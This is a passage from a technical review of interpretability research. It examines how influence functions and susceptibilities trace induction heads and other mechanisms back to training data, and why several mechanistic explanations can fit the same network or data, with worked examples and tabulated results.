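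The estimate can be checked on the short sequence a b a a b a b b a, where a is followed by b three times and by a once. Suppose the model has a single weight, the log-odds of b after an a. Training sets the probability of b after an a to *f* = 3/4. At that point ∇f and H both equal 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and the loss on a further b has a gradient of −1/4, so the influence of that b is 1/4. Each example has a weight of 1/4 in the average, so adding one means ε = 1/4, and the estimated probability rises by 1/16 to 0.813. Retraining gives 4/5 = 0.800. For deleting the only a that follows an a, the formula predicts 0.938 and retraining gives 1, a larger error because the estimate gets worse as the change gets bigger.

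H is very large in a real network. A weight matrix with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a Hessian with 100 million entries. The usual shortcut, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian from two small matrices, the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. It then uses gradients from individual examples to correct the scale of the curvature in each direction.

### From a whole network to one head

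Influence functions usually estimate how a training example affects the loss on a test example. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces that loss with a score for what one component does, and computes gradients and curvature only over that component's parameters.

For a previous-token head (the copying head of an induction circuit), the score is the head's average attention to the preceding position on random sequences. Only the query and key matrices affect this score. In the smallest network studied, these matrices hold 8,192 numbers per head, and EK-FAC represents their curvature with one 128 × 128 matrix and one 64 × 64 matrix.

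For an induction head, the test sequences repeat a random block of tokens. The score sums the head's direct contributions to the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. All four of the head's matrices affect this score. The method treats the query and key matrices as one block, because they act together, and adds the influences computed for the value and output matrices. A variant that scored only the attention pattern selected less effective examples.

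Two assumptions are doubtful. The derivation needs a network at a minimum of the loss, but the researchers apply it while the head is forming, when the weights are still changing quickly. They also leave out indirect effects. An example that improves the copying head may thereby help the induction head that depends on it, but the score for the induction head's parameters doesn't include this. The researchers left these effects out deliberately, because adding up influence along the whole path would mix the two heads' effects.

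### Deleting and duplicating examples

These doubts make it important to test by retraining. The group retrained four Pythia language models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, on natural text, keeping the original data order and settings. For each model, they scored every training sequence from the period in which the head forms, usually about a million sequences. They then either removed roughly the top-scoring tenth from the training signal or inserted extra copies of those sequences.

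Removing the highest-ranked sequences delayed or weakened both kinds of head, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect, so the ranking does find examples that affect how the heads form, even though its assumptions are shaky.

Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, tables of numbers and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Sequences chosen for one induction head also scored about ten times higher on the other induction heads than on most of the remaining heads, and changing them affected the other induction heads too. The method therefore seems to trace data to the induction mechanism in general rather than to the particular head used to choose the sequences. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened under an intervention while others strengthened, so a drop in one head's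 score can overstate the damage to the network as a whole.

Networks trained with and without the selected sequences eventually reached similar scores, which is evidence against the paper's description of those sequences as necessary for the circuit. Useful sequences were also spread evenly through training. Sequences from other periods worked about as well when substituted for the selected ones, and the induction score still rose noticeably when the researchers masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window. The experiment supports the claim that the selected sequences affect how soon the head forms. Whether it forms at all depends on something common to much of the corpus. Deleting a tenth of the sequences leaves plenty of repetition in the rest, so the experiment can't show what would happen without repetition.

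It also doesn't identify the property that makes a sequence useful. Matched controls showed that repeated word pairs and triples explain only part of the effect. To search for that property, the group gave a language model the top 2,000 sequences from the smallest model. The language model described about 900 patterns and wrote a program to generate text from each.

| Model | Score without synthetic data | Score with synthetic data |
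|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

*Induction head scores at the end of the studied period, with and without text generated from the 14M model's patterns.*

Patterns taken from the 160M model itself raised its score only to 0.521. In the smallest model, generated text worked better than the natural sequences when the group inserted 12,500 or 25,000 sequences, but worse at 100,000. The group suggests that the templates run out of variety. The generated text keeps the form of the originals but drops most of their meaning, so its effect is good evidence that form is what matters. But the 900 templates combine many properties, so the experiment does not yet isolate a single data factor.

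In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads. The group considers this direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, but grants that hidden confounders are possible. For example, repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other components.

### How a head responds to a shift in the data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of estimate, borrowed from physics. A magnet's susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation in response to a weak external field. For a network, the weak field corresponds to a small shift in the training data.

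Instead of a single set of trained weights w\*, they consider the whole neighbourhood around it, and give each setting *w* a probability proportional to

exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² ).

L is the average loss, nβ sets how unlikely high-loss weights are, and γ keeps *w* close to w\*. Now mix a little of a second data distribution q′ into the original *q*:

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

The loss becomes L + h·ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on *q′* minus the loss on *q*. The *susceptibility* χ of a measurement φ is the rate at which the average of φ over the neighbourhood changes with *h*, divided by nβ.

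That average is a ratio of two integrals, both of which contain the factor exp(−nβ·h·ΔL). Differentiating the numerator at *h* = 0 gives −nβ⟨φ·ΔL⟩, and differentiating the denominator gives +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩, where angle brackets mean averages at *h* = 0. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −( ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The mixture no longer appears on the right-hand side, so a researcher can sample weights once, under the original data, and reuse those samples for any number of shifts.

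For an attention head, φ is the rise in average loss, L(w) − L(w\*), when only that head's weights vary. The smallest possible shift gives extra weight to one token in one context, and ΔL is then that token's loss minus the average loss.

Baker and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained weights, this method repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w\*. They run four chains of 100 or 200 steps each. They call the quality of this sampling the main limitation, because researchers do not yet understand well how its settings affect the estimates.

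### What the signs mean

Here is an invented case with three samples of one head's weights.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
| Rise in loss on a token the head helps to predict | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.013 |
| Rise in loss on a token the head doesn't affect | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.007 |
| Rise in loss on a token the head works against | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.013 |

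*How susceptibilities follow from the way losses change together.*

Damaging the head hurts prediction of the first token more than average, which gives a negative value. Baker and colleagues say that the head *expresses* such a token. They interpret a positive value as *suppression*, meaning that the head makes the token less likely.

The third row is a reason for caution about that second reading. The head has no effect on this token, yet the value is positive because ΔL subtracts the average loss. The values average to zero over the whole training distribution, so the sign is relative to the average token. A positive value may mean suppression, or only that the token depends on the head less than average.

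### A matrix of tokens and heads

The susceptibilities form a matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. Principal component analysis breaks this matrix into patterns, each pairing a group of tokens with a group of heads that respond to them in similar ways.

Baker and colleagues tried this on a 3-million-parameter transformer trained on part of the Pile. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several collections, including computer code, legal opinions and patents.

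The first component accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. Word endings and closing brackets tend to be positive for all heads, and word starts and spaces negative, which the group interprets as the network having learned where words begin and end. Because the component is nearly uniform across heads, it is almost useless for attributing functions to them.

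The second component accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. In the data, it contrasted repeated token pairs with word endings. The same separation appeared in all four networks trained from different random starts. The third component partly matched heads that predict closing brackets.

Such a small component isolates a real circuit with impressive consistency. However, earlier ablation studies had already identified these heads. A researcher without that knowledge would have to decide which of several tiny components to take seriously. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same network during training and found that the first component's share fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end, as the heads became more specialised.

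*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why tokens group together in this way. It treats the true next-token probabilities as a large table of contexts and continuations, and decomposes the table into *modes*, patterns that link groups of contexts to groups of continuations. A token's susceptibility is then a sum over modes, where each term is the mode's contribution to that token following its context, multiplied by the network's response to the mode. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities.

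In Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters of tokens, such as the exponent 2 in algebra and opening brackets in function calls. They hypothesised that these clusters reflect modes but could not check, because computing the modes requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for natural text. A researcher could test the hypothesis on a process like the A/B chain, whose modes follow directly from its transition probabilities.

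### Choosing data to shape a mechanism

If a matrix of susceptibilities predicts how a network responds to a change in the data, its inverse should give the change that produces a chosen response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

dμ = χ·dh,

where dh lists small changes in the weight of each kind of data and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measurements. Usually many data changes would give the same response. The pseudoinverse χ⁺ picks the smallest one:

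dh = χ⁺·dμ.

When the target matches the head side of a single component, the answer is that component's token side. To control the induction circuit, one therefore reweights tokens according to their position on the second component.

Wang and Murfet trained new copies of the 3-million-parameter network, multiplying the loss on strongly induction-like tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four networks for each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and became stronger. Networks trained with a multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

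In this experiment, the researchers removed the training signal from nearly the whole class of tokens throughout training, whereas the Pythia experiment removed a tenth of the sequences for a limited period, which only caused a delay. Together, the two results suggest that induction heads need training signal from this class of tokens, but not from any particular members of it. However, the second component isn't a pure measure of repetition, and the intervention also changed how the heads responded to some other patterns, such as numbers and word endings.

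Wang and Murfet also don't report a comparison with a much simpler intervention, changing the weight of every repeated pair found by a text search, so it is unclear how much the susceptibilities contributed. Computing enough susceptibilities for this experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the computation needed to train the network. That is more than enough to train the 320 networks in the full design for five data properties.

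### Two rules that fit the same parentheses

Wang and Murfet's second experiment used data of known structure. In it, a transformer decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data omit every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't correctly nested, such as `))((`. Two rules therefore correctly classify all the training data: *Nested*, which checks the nesting, and *Equal-Count*, which only compares the totals. A network's answers on the omitted sequences show which rule it has learned, since Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

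According to the theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the probability distribution over weights puts more probability on the one with the lower *local learning coefficient*. This number is low when many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The plan was to add training examples that raise the coefficient of the unwanted solution.

The researchers measured the susceptibility of 1,024 sequences in 30 trained networks and looked for sequences that affected the two solutions differently. They found two recognisable types:

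- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the sequence as the reverse, as in `)))(`.

Both rules reject both types of sequence, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet generated many more of each type, replaced ordinary incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

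| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

*Higher accuracy means that more networks behave as Nested requires.*

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The measured coefficients had changed as planned, rising for Nested and staying about the same for Equal-Count.

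The "almost equal" data also pushed the networks in the intended direction. The researchers had meant to do this by raising the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the coefficients of both solutions fell, and Nested's fell further. They suggest that the change was too large for a method based on infinitesimal shifts, which is plausible because they replaced about two-thirds of the incorrect sequences. From the final accuracies alone, they would have counted this as a second confirmation of the mechanism.

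The argument also assumes that ordinary training, which does not sample from a probability distribution over weights, favours the same solutions as such a distribution. Wang and Murfet treat this as a hypothesis with some support. The experiment covers whole networks, so it doesn't show which heads carry out either rule.

### Shifting a real parameter of the process

Mixing two text collections changes many things at once, but with generated data one can differentiate with respect to a parameter of the generating process. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with percolation, a standard model in physics. Each site of a 16 × 16 grid is occupied with probability *h*, and the program keeps only grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned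 to predict the sites one at a time on grids with *h* between 0.35 and 0.6.

The derivative of the loss with respect to *h* has an exact form:

dL/dh = Cov(K, ℓ) / (h(1 − h)),

where K is the number of occupied sites in a grid, ℓ is the network's loss on that grid, and the covariance runs over grids. Putting this in place of ΔL gives the susceptibility.

The overall susceptibility reflected how well the network was calibrated for different values of *h*, and had little to do with connected paths. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore separated out the loss at *critical* sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the network has already seen. The contribution of these sites to the susceptibility was positive throughout and largest at low *h*, which they took to mean that sparse grids make paths easier to learn. When they retrained on data biased towards low or high *h*,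 the networks trained on sparser grids did learn to generate connected paths faster. The network's loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly.

In their other example, a transformer predicts how particles move and collide in a box. This data has no ready-made parameter, so the group created one by reweighting each state *x* by exp(h·ψ(x)), where ψ is the total collision force. The susceptibility of the attention heads, taken together, was positive early in training and turned negative just as the network's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat. This fits the idea that the heads pass information between colliding particles, but the evidence is only that the two changes happened at the same time, without retraining or ablation.

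The same reweighting would work for any countable property, such as the number of BB pairs in a sequence, but with data from many different chains it has the same problem as conditioning. Choosing natural documents by their influence also has this problem, because selecting a document also selects all its other properties.

### How the two methods compare

The methods are closely related. If the loss around w\* were an exact quadratic bowl and γ were negligible, the sampled weights would have covariance H⁻¹/(nβ), and −Cov(f, ℓ) would equal the influence function divided by nβ for small changes. Baker and colleagues therefore describe influence functions, in their Bayesian form, as a special case of susceptibilities. Sampling needs neither an exact bowl nor an inverse of H, which doesn't exist where the loss is completely flat in some direction.

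The larger difference is in what they measure. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* scores a head's function, so the researcher must already know what the head does. Susceptibilities can be computed without that knowledge, but their standard measurement is the rise in loss as the head's weights vary. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient of this measurement is zero, so its influence function would be zero too. The susceptibility instead measures a change in curvature, which describes how tightly the data constrain the head. An induction head's susceptibility therefore doesn't predict whether the head will copy better or worse.

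The methods' compute requirements are hard to compare because their outputs differ. Tracing one head took 12 GPU-hours in Pythia-14M, 47 in the 160M model and 384 in OLMo-2-7B. The group tested the results by retraining only in models up to 160M. Baker and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours to compute token susceptibilities for all 16 heads in their much smaller network. They estimated the cost for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at about $5,000 for a single checkpoint.

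The causal evidence comes from the retraining that followed the two estimates, not from the estimates themselves. Both estimates describe the response to a very small change near one set of weights, whereas a head forms over thousands of steps in which all the weights move. In Reddy's experiments, a large number of classes helped the induction head form by slowing memorisation elsewhere in the network. An estimate made at one checkpoint could easily miss such a cause.

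| Test | Training data | Structure known? | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or duplicating influential sequences | Natural text | No | Heads formed later or sooner |
| Adding sequences from 900 templates | Natural text with generated insertions | Only the insertions | Higher induction scores |
| Reweighting induction-like tokens | Natural text | No | Heads nearly absent, or sooner and stronger |
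| Adding selected parentheses | Generated | Yes | More networks learned the favoured rule |
| Biasing the density of grids | Generated | Yes | Paths learned faster or slower |
| Tracking collision forces | Simulated | Yes | No retraining |

*The tests of both methods and the data they used.*

The tests that trace training data to particular attention heads all used natural text, while the tests on data with known statistical structure covered only whole networks or all the attention heads together. Two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains would allow a test of individual heads on data with known structure, because the process that generates the data and the circuit are both well understood, and retraining takes little enough compute to check each prediction directly.

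## When do several mechanisms explain the same behaviour equally well?

Checking an explanation against the truth only works if there is a single right answer. *Identifiability*, a term from statistics, means that the available evidence is enough to single out one explanation. It can fail when several processes produce the same data, several networks solve the same task, or several explanations fit the same network.

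### Different processes with the same data

In the common-cause data of Mohammadpour and Franke, a cause X has children Y₁ and Y₂. Suppose each child matches X with probability 0.8. A second program could instead draw Y₁ first, with equal probabilities, then make X match Y₁ with probability 0.8, and then make Y₂ match X with probability 0.8. In this chain, X is an effect of Y₁ instead of its cause.

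Each combination of values has the same probability under both programs. That probability is the product of ½, a factor for the link between X and Y₁, and a factor for the link between X and Y₂. Each factor is 0.8 if the two linked values match and 0.2 if they don't. For example, the probability that all three values are + is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The training data are therefore statistically identical, and no experiment on trained networks, however many, can reveal which program produced the data. This includes the joint intervention that showed one belief driving two predictions, because the correct belief about X is the same under both programs.

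The data do rule out some alternatives. If Y₁ and Y₂ were independent causes of X, they would agree 50% of the time instead of 68%. To distinguish the common cause from the chain, the researcher has to intervene in the process. Suppose the program sometimes overwrites Y₁ with a random value before it generates anything that depends on Y₁, and marks those cases with an extra token. In the chain, X still matches the new Y₁ 80% of the time, but under the common cause it matches only 50% of the time. A network trained on the marked sequences would have to learn different predictions depending on which program generated them.

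Different hidden-state models can also generate the same data. For example, a fair coin can be written as a hidden Markov model with two states that each emit heads half the time. A researcher who generated data from this two-state model could probe a network that predicts the data as well as possible and find no trace of the current state, because the state doesn't affect the tokens.

One can write the probability of a sequence as a row vector times one matrix per token times a column vector. In a hidden Markov model, each matrix contains the probabilities of moving between states and emitting its token. Replacing each matrix T by S⁻¹TS, for any invertible S, and adjusting the two vectors to match leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. If the new matrices contain negative numbers, they no longer describe movement between hidden states, but they still describe the same process.

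For some processes, the only small description is of this general kind. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs on a process that a single quantum bit can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Three numbers describe the state of a quantum bit, so an ordinary network can store it without quantum hardware. The researchers fitted maps from activations to beliefs, as in the Mess3 experiments, and compared the fit for the quantum model with the fits for a finite classical approximation and for untrained networks. They concluded that both kinds of network had learned the geometry of the quantum model.

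This evidence helps us choose between model sizes but not between coordinate systems. The fitted map can stretch and rotate the activations, so it fits equally well when T is changed to S⁻¹TS. The same point can be described as a quantum state or as a compact list of predictions about future tokens.

### Different networks for the same task

At least two algorithms for modular addition can use a circular representation of the numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention multiplied sines and cosines, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The paper calls this the *Clock* algorithm. Its score for a candidate answer *c* at one frequency *w* is again cos(w(a + b − c)).

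A second network had constant attention weights, so its attention could not multiply. It used the average of the two embeddings instead, which is the point halfway between *a* and *b*:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint depends only on a + b. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so later layers have to treat opposite points alike, and an absolute value is enough for that. Each answer then corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name *Pizza*. The score is

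|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because the midpoint can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. On the circle with frequency 17, the right answer scores 1 when the two numbers are equal but only 0.03 when they differ by 26. In that case, the right answer still scores 0.53 and 0.34 on the network's two other main circles, which have frequencies 3 and 44.

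Both algorithms can answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, so held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The group used other tests.

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the six main directions of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

*Tests that separate Pizza (left) from Clock (right).*

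If a network uses only the average of the embeddings, a small change to *a*'s embedding has the same effect as the same change to *b*'s, so the gradients with respect to the two embeddings are equal. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for Pizza, whose logits depend on *a* − *b*.

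The group also compared each formula with the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula explained 75%, so anyone who had tested only the Clock formula might have accepted it. A similar factor, cos²(w(a − b)/2), appears in the formula that He and colleagues derived for a network without attention.

Inspecting a network's weights can also be misleading. The constant-attention network's embedding contained three further circles, but the network reached only 16.7% accuracy with those alone, compared with 99.7% with the main three. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles helped early in training and later went unused. They also found networks that combined several imperfect versions of Pizza, and others whose embeddings formed no circle at all. Small changes to the architecture or the random starting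 weights were enough to change which solution a network learned from the same training data.

Different architectures can also reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms. In *associative recall*, a network reads key-value pairs such as A 2, C 3, F 9, D 1, then one of the keys, such as C, and has to output its value, 3. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained standard attention networks and several alternatives that need less compute on lists of 32 pairs. The best attention network reached 100% accuracy, and two of the alternatives, Based and Mamba, reached 99.1% and 91.3%.

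To find out how each network solved the task, the group corrupted the relevant key in the list, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored one activation at a time from the uncorrupted run and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. In the attention networks and in Based, restoring the second layer's input at the value recovered the probability. These networks had already attached C to the 3 when they processed the 3, as an induction circuit does. In Mamba, restoring the activation at the final C recovered it, so the network looked up the value only when it reached the question.

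Arora and colleagues repeated this with parent-child pairs from a grammar, so the distance between the two members varies. The mechanisms stayed the same, but in one setting Mamba reached 92.2% accuracy and attention 80.9%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the mechanism, at least on lists of one length. Longer lists might be more informative, because theoretical work the group cites shows that direct lookup has less capacity than induction.

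Training from many random starts shows how often each solution occurs. Almost a third of Mohammadpour and Franke's 45 networks relied on the second attention layer instead of the first, so an explanation based on the first layer would be wrong for them. These counts describe only one architecture and one training procedure. A solution that never appears in 45 runs may still exist, and slightly wider networks may learn it more often.

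### Different explanations of the same network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found thousands of explanations even for a single trained network with six hidden neurons. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits.

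A search of the network found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each neuron in a circuit can be labelled with a logical step that is consistent with its activations. On average, each circuit allowed 536 complete sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such changes for which the outputs agree. With only two candidate algorithms, the group found 159 ways of assigning variables to neurons that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

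Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

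These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they use the same algorithm and differ only in where it is located. A circuit is therefore incompatible with a copy of itself that has one superfluous connection. Many of the 85 circuits also don't conflict if each is claimed only to be *sufficient* for XOR.

The task is also simple enough that many mechanisms can perform it. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so each intermediate step sorts four cases into two groups, and many ways of sorting them will work. Training the network to compute more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, which suggests that more complex behaviour constrains the mechanism more.

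The circuit search removes everything outside a circuit and checks that the circuit still computes XOR. Adding a test of necessity, which disables the circuit and leaves the rest of the network in place, would exclude more candidates, though another part of the network may compensate, as in self-repair. The group recommends requiring evidence that the excluded parts don't matter. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

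### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In these searches, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. Many researchers instead look for variables spread across a whole layer. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible and usually linear function that converts the layer's activations into new variables. They then change one variable, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

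*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task if the map is unrestricted. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that in every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

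Because each input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can assign each activation the correct value of any variable the algorithm uses, much as a lookup table would. Intervention tests don't expose this, because the same map also converts the changed variables back into an activation, and it can convert them into one that makes the network give the desired output.

The group then showed that one can train such maps in practice. In one task, a network compares the items in each of two pairs and reports whether the two comparisons give the same result. With linear maps, the comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the network makes them. With flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer and exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

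Another task is to complete sentences that introduce two people and then break off, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. The candidate algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses between them. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it, though less well, with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

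A suitable map exists in theory, but the maps tested in practice didn't always work. For an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

Two controls help to detect an empty alignment. If a map works equally well on an untrained network, its success is not evidence of what training produced. Testing on new inputs also helps if they differ enough from the map's training data. The group's maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data, as a lookup table would.

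Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's. But the map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task. A linear map also misses anything that a network stores non-linearly. There is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

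### Patching through a dormant direction

Ambiguity remains even if the map looks for a single linear direction. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction *v* of length 1, the activation h_B on one input becomes

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v,

where h_A is the activation on the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave a small example of how this can mislead. An input *x* produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is

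0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The obvious explanation is that h₃ carries the input to the output. h₃ is 5 when the input is 5, and setting h₃ to 5 when the input is 1 changes the output to 5.

Patching between the same two inputs along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. But h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is zero for every input. The patch uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which activates a path that the network never uses.

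The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. They used distributed alignment search to find the direction that records which name came first. This method trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They searched a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output.

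| What the patch replaces | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

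*Patching results in GPT-2 Small. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.*

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, which contains that direction. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. They conclude that the patch activated a dormant path. When they patched a direction in the residual stream instead, the effect survived the same removal.

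Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, which members of the group had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They tested h₃, the direction in the three-value network that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, by removing its disconnected part. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The test therefore wrongly rejects h₃.

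By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps two-fifths of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. These numbers depend on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, turns both directions into the same vector, so both patches give an output of 5 and both directions pass the test. The test can't single out h₃ with or without rescaling.

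Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this tiny network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because a comparable rotation would have to mix a feed-forward layer's activations with those of the residual stream.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward layer flipped only about 4% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% loss of preference can be trivial, since a model that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost half its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and noted that several components often share a task, so three contributions of this size could together flip the prediction.

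In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could just make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Both groups locate the information in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues ran their own search and found that a direction there flipped about 70% of predictions, against 4% for one in the feed-forward layer. The groups disagree about whether to call the feed-forward direction an illusion or a fact about the geometry of the network. Two useful checks are patching the whole component and tracing which earlier heads write to the direction and which later heads read from it.

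### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers would accept several explanations as long as each can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view and read part of the reply by Wu and colleagues as an argument for it. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but predict the same results.

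The comparison holds only if the rival explanations agree on every experiment that matters, and those in this section often don't. Clock and Pizza give the same sums, but they predict different accuracy when only one circle remains. In the three-value network, patching along the misleading direction gives perfect control of the output, but someone who concluded from this that h₁ and h₂ carry the input would wrongly expect holding both at zero to change the output. A pragmatic explanation therefore has to include the range of inputs and interventions over which it works.

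Before retraining, a researcher tracing mechanisms back to training data has to decide whether the claim is about a location, an algorithm or a behaviour, because the choice affects what counts as a result. If a network retrained without one data factor still computes XOR but uses different neurons, a score tied to the original circuit would drop, a score for the algorithm might stay the same, and accuracy would not change.

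## Do interpretability methods recover structure that is known in advance?

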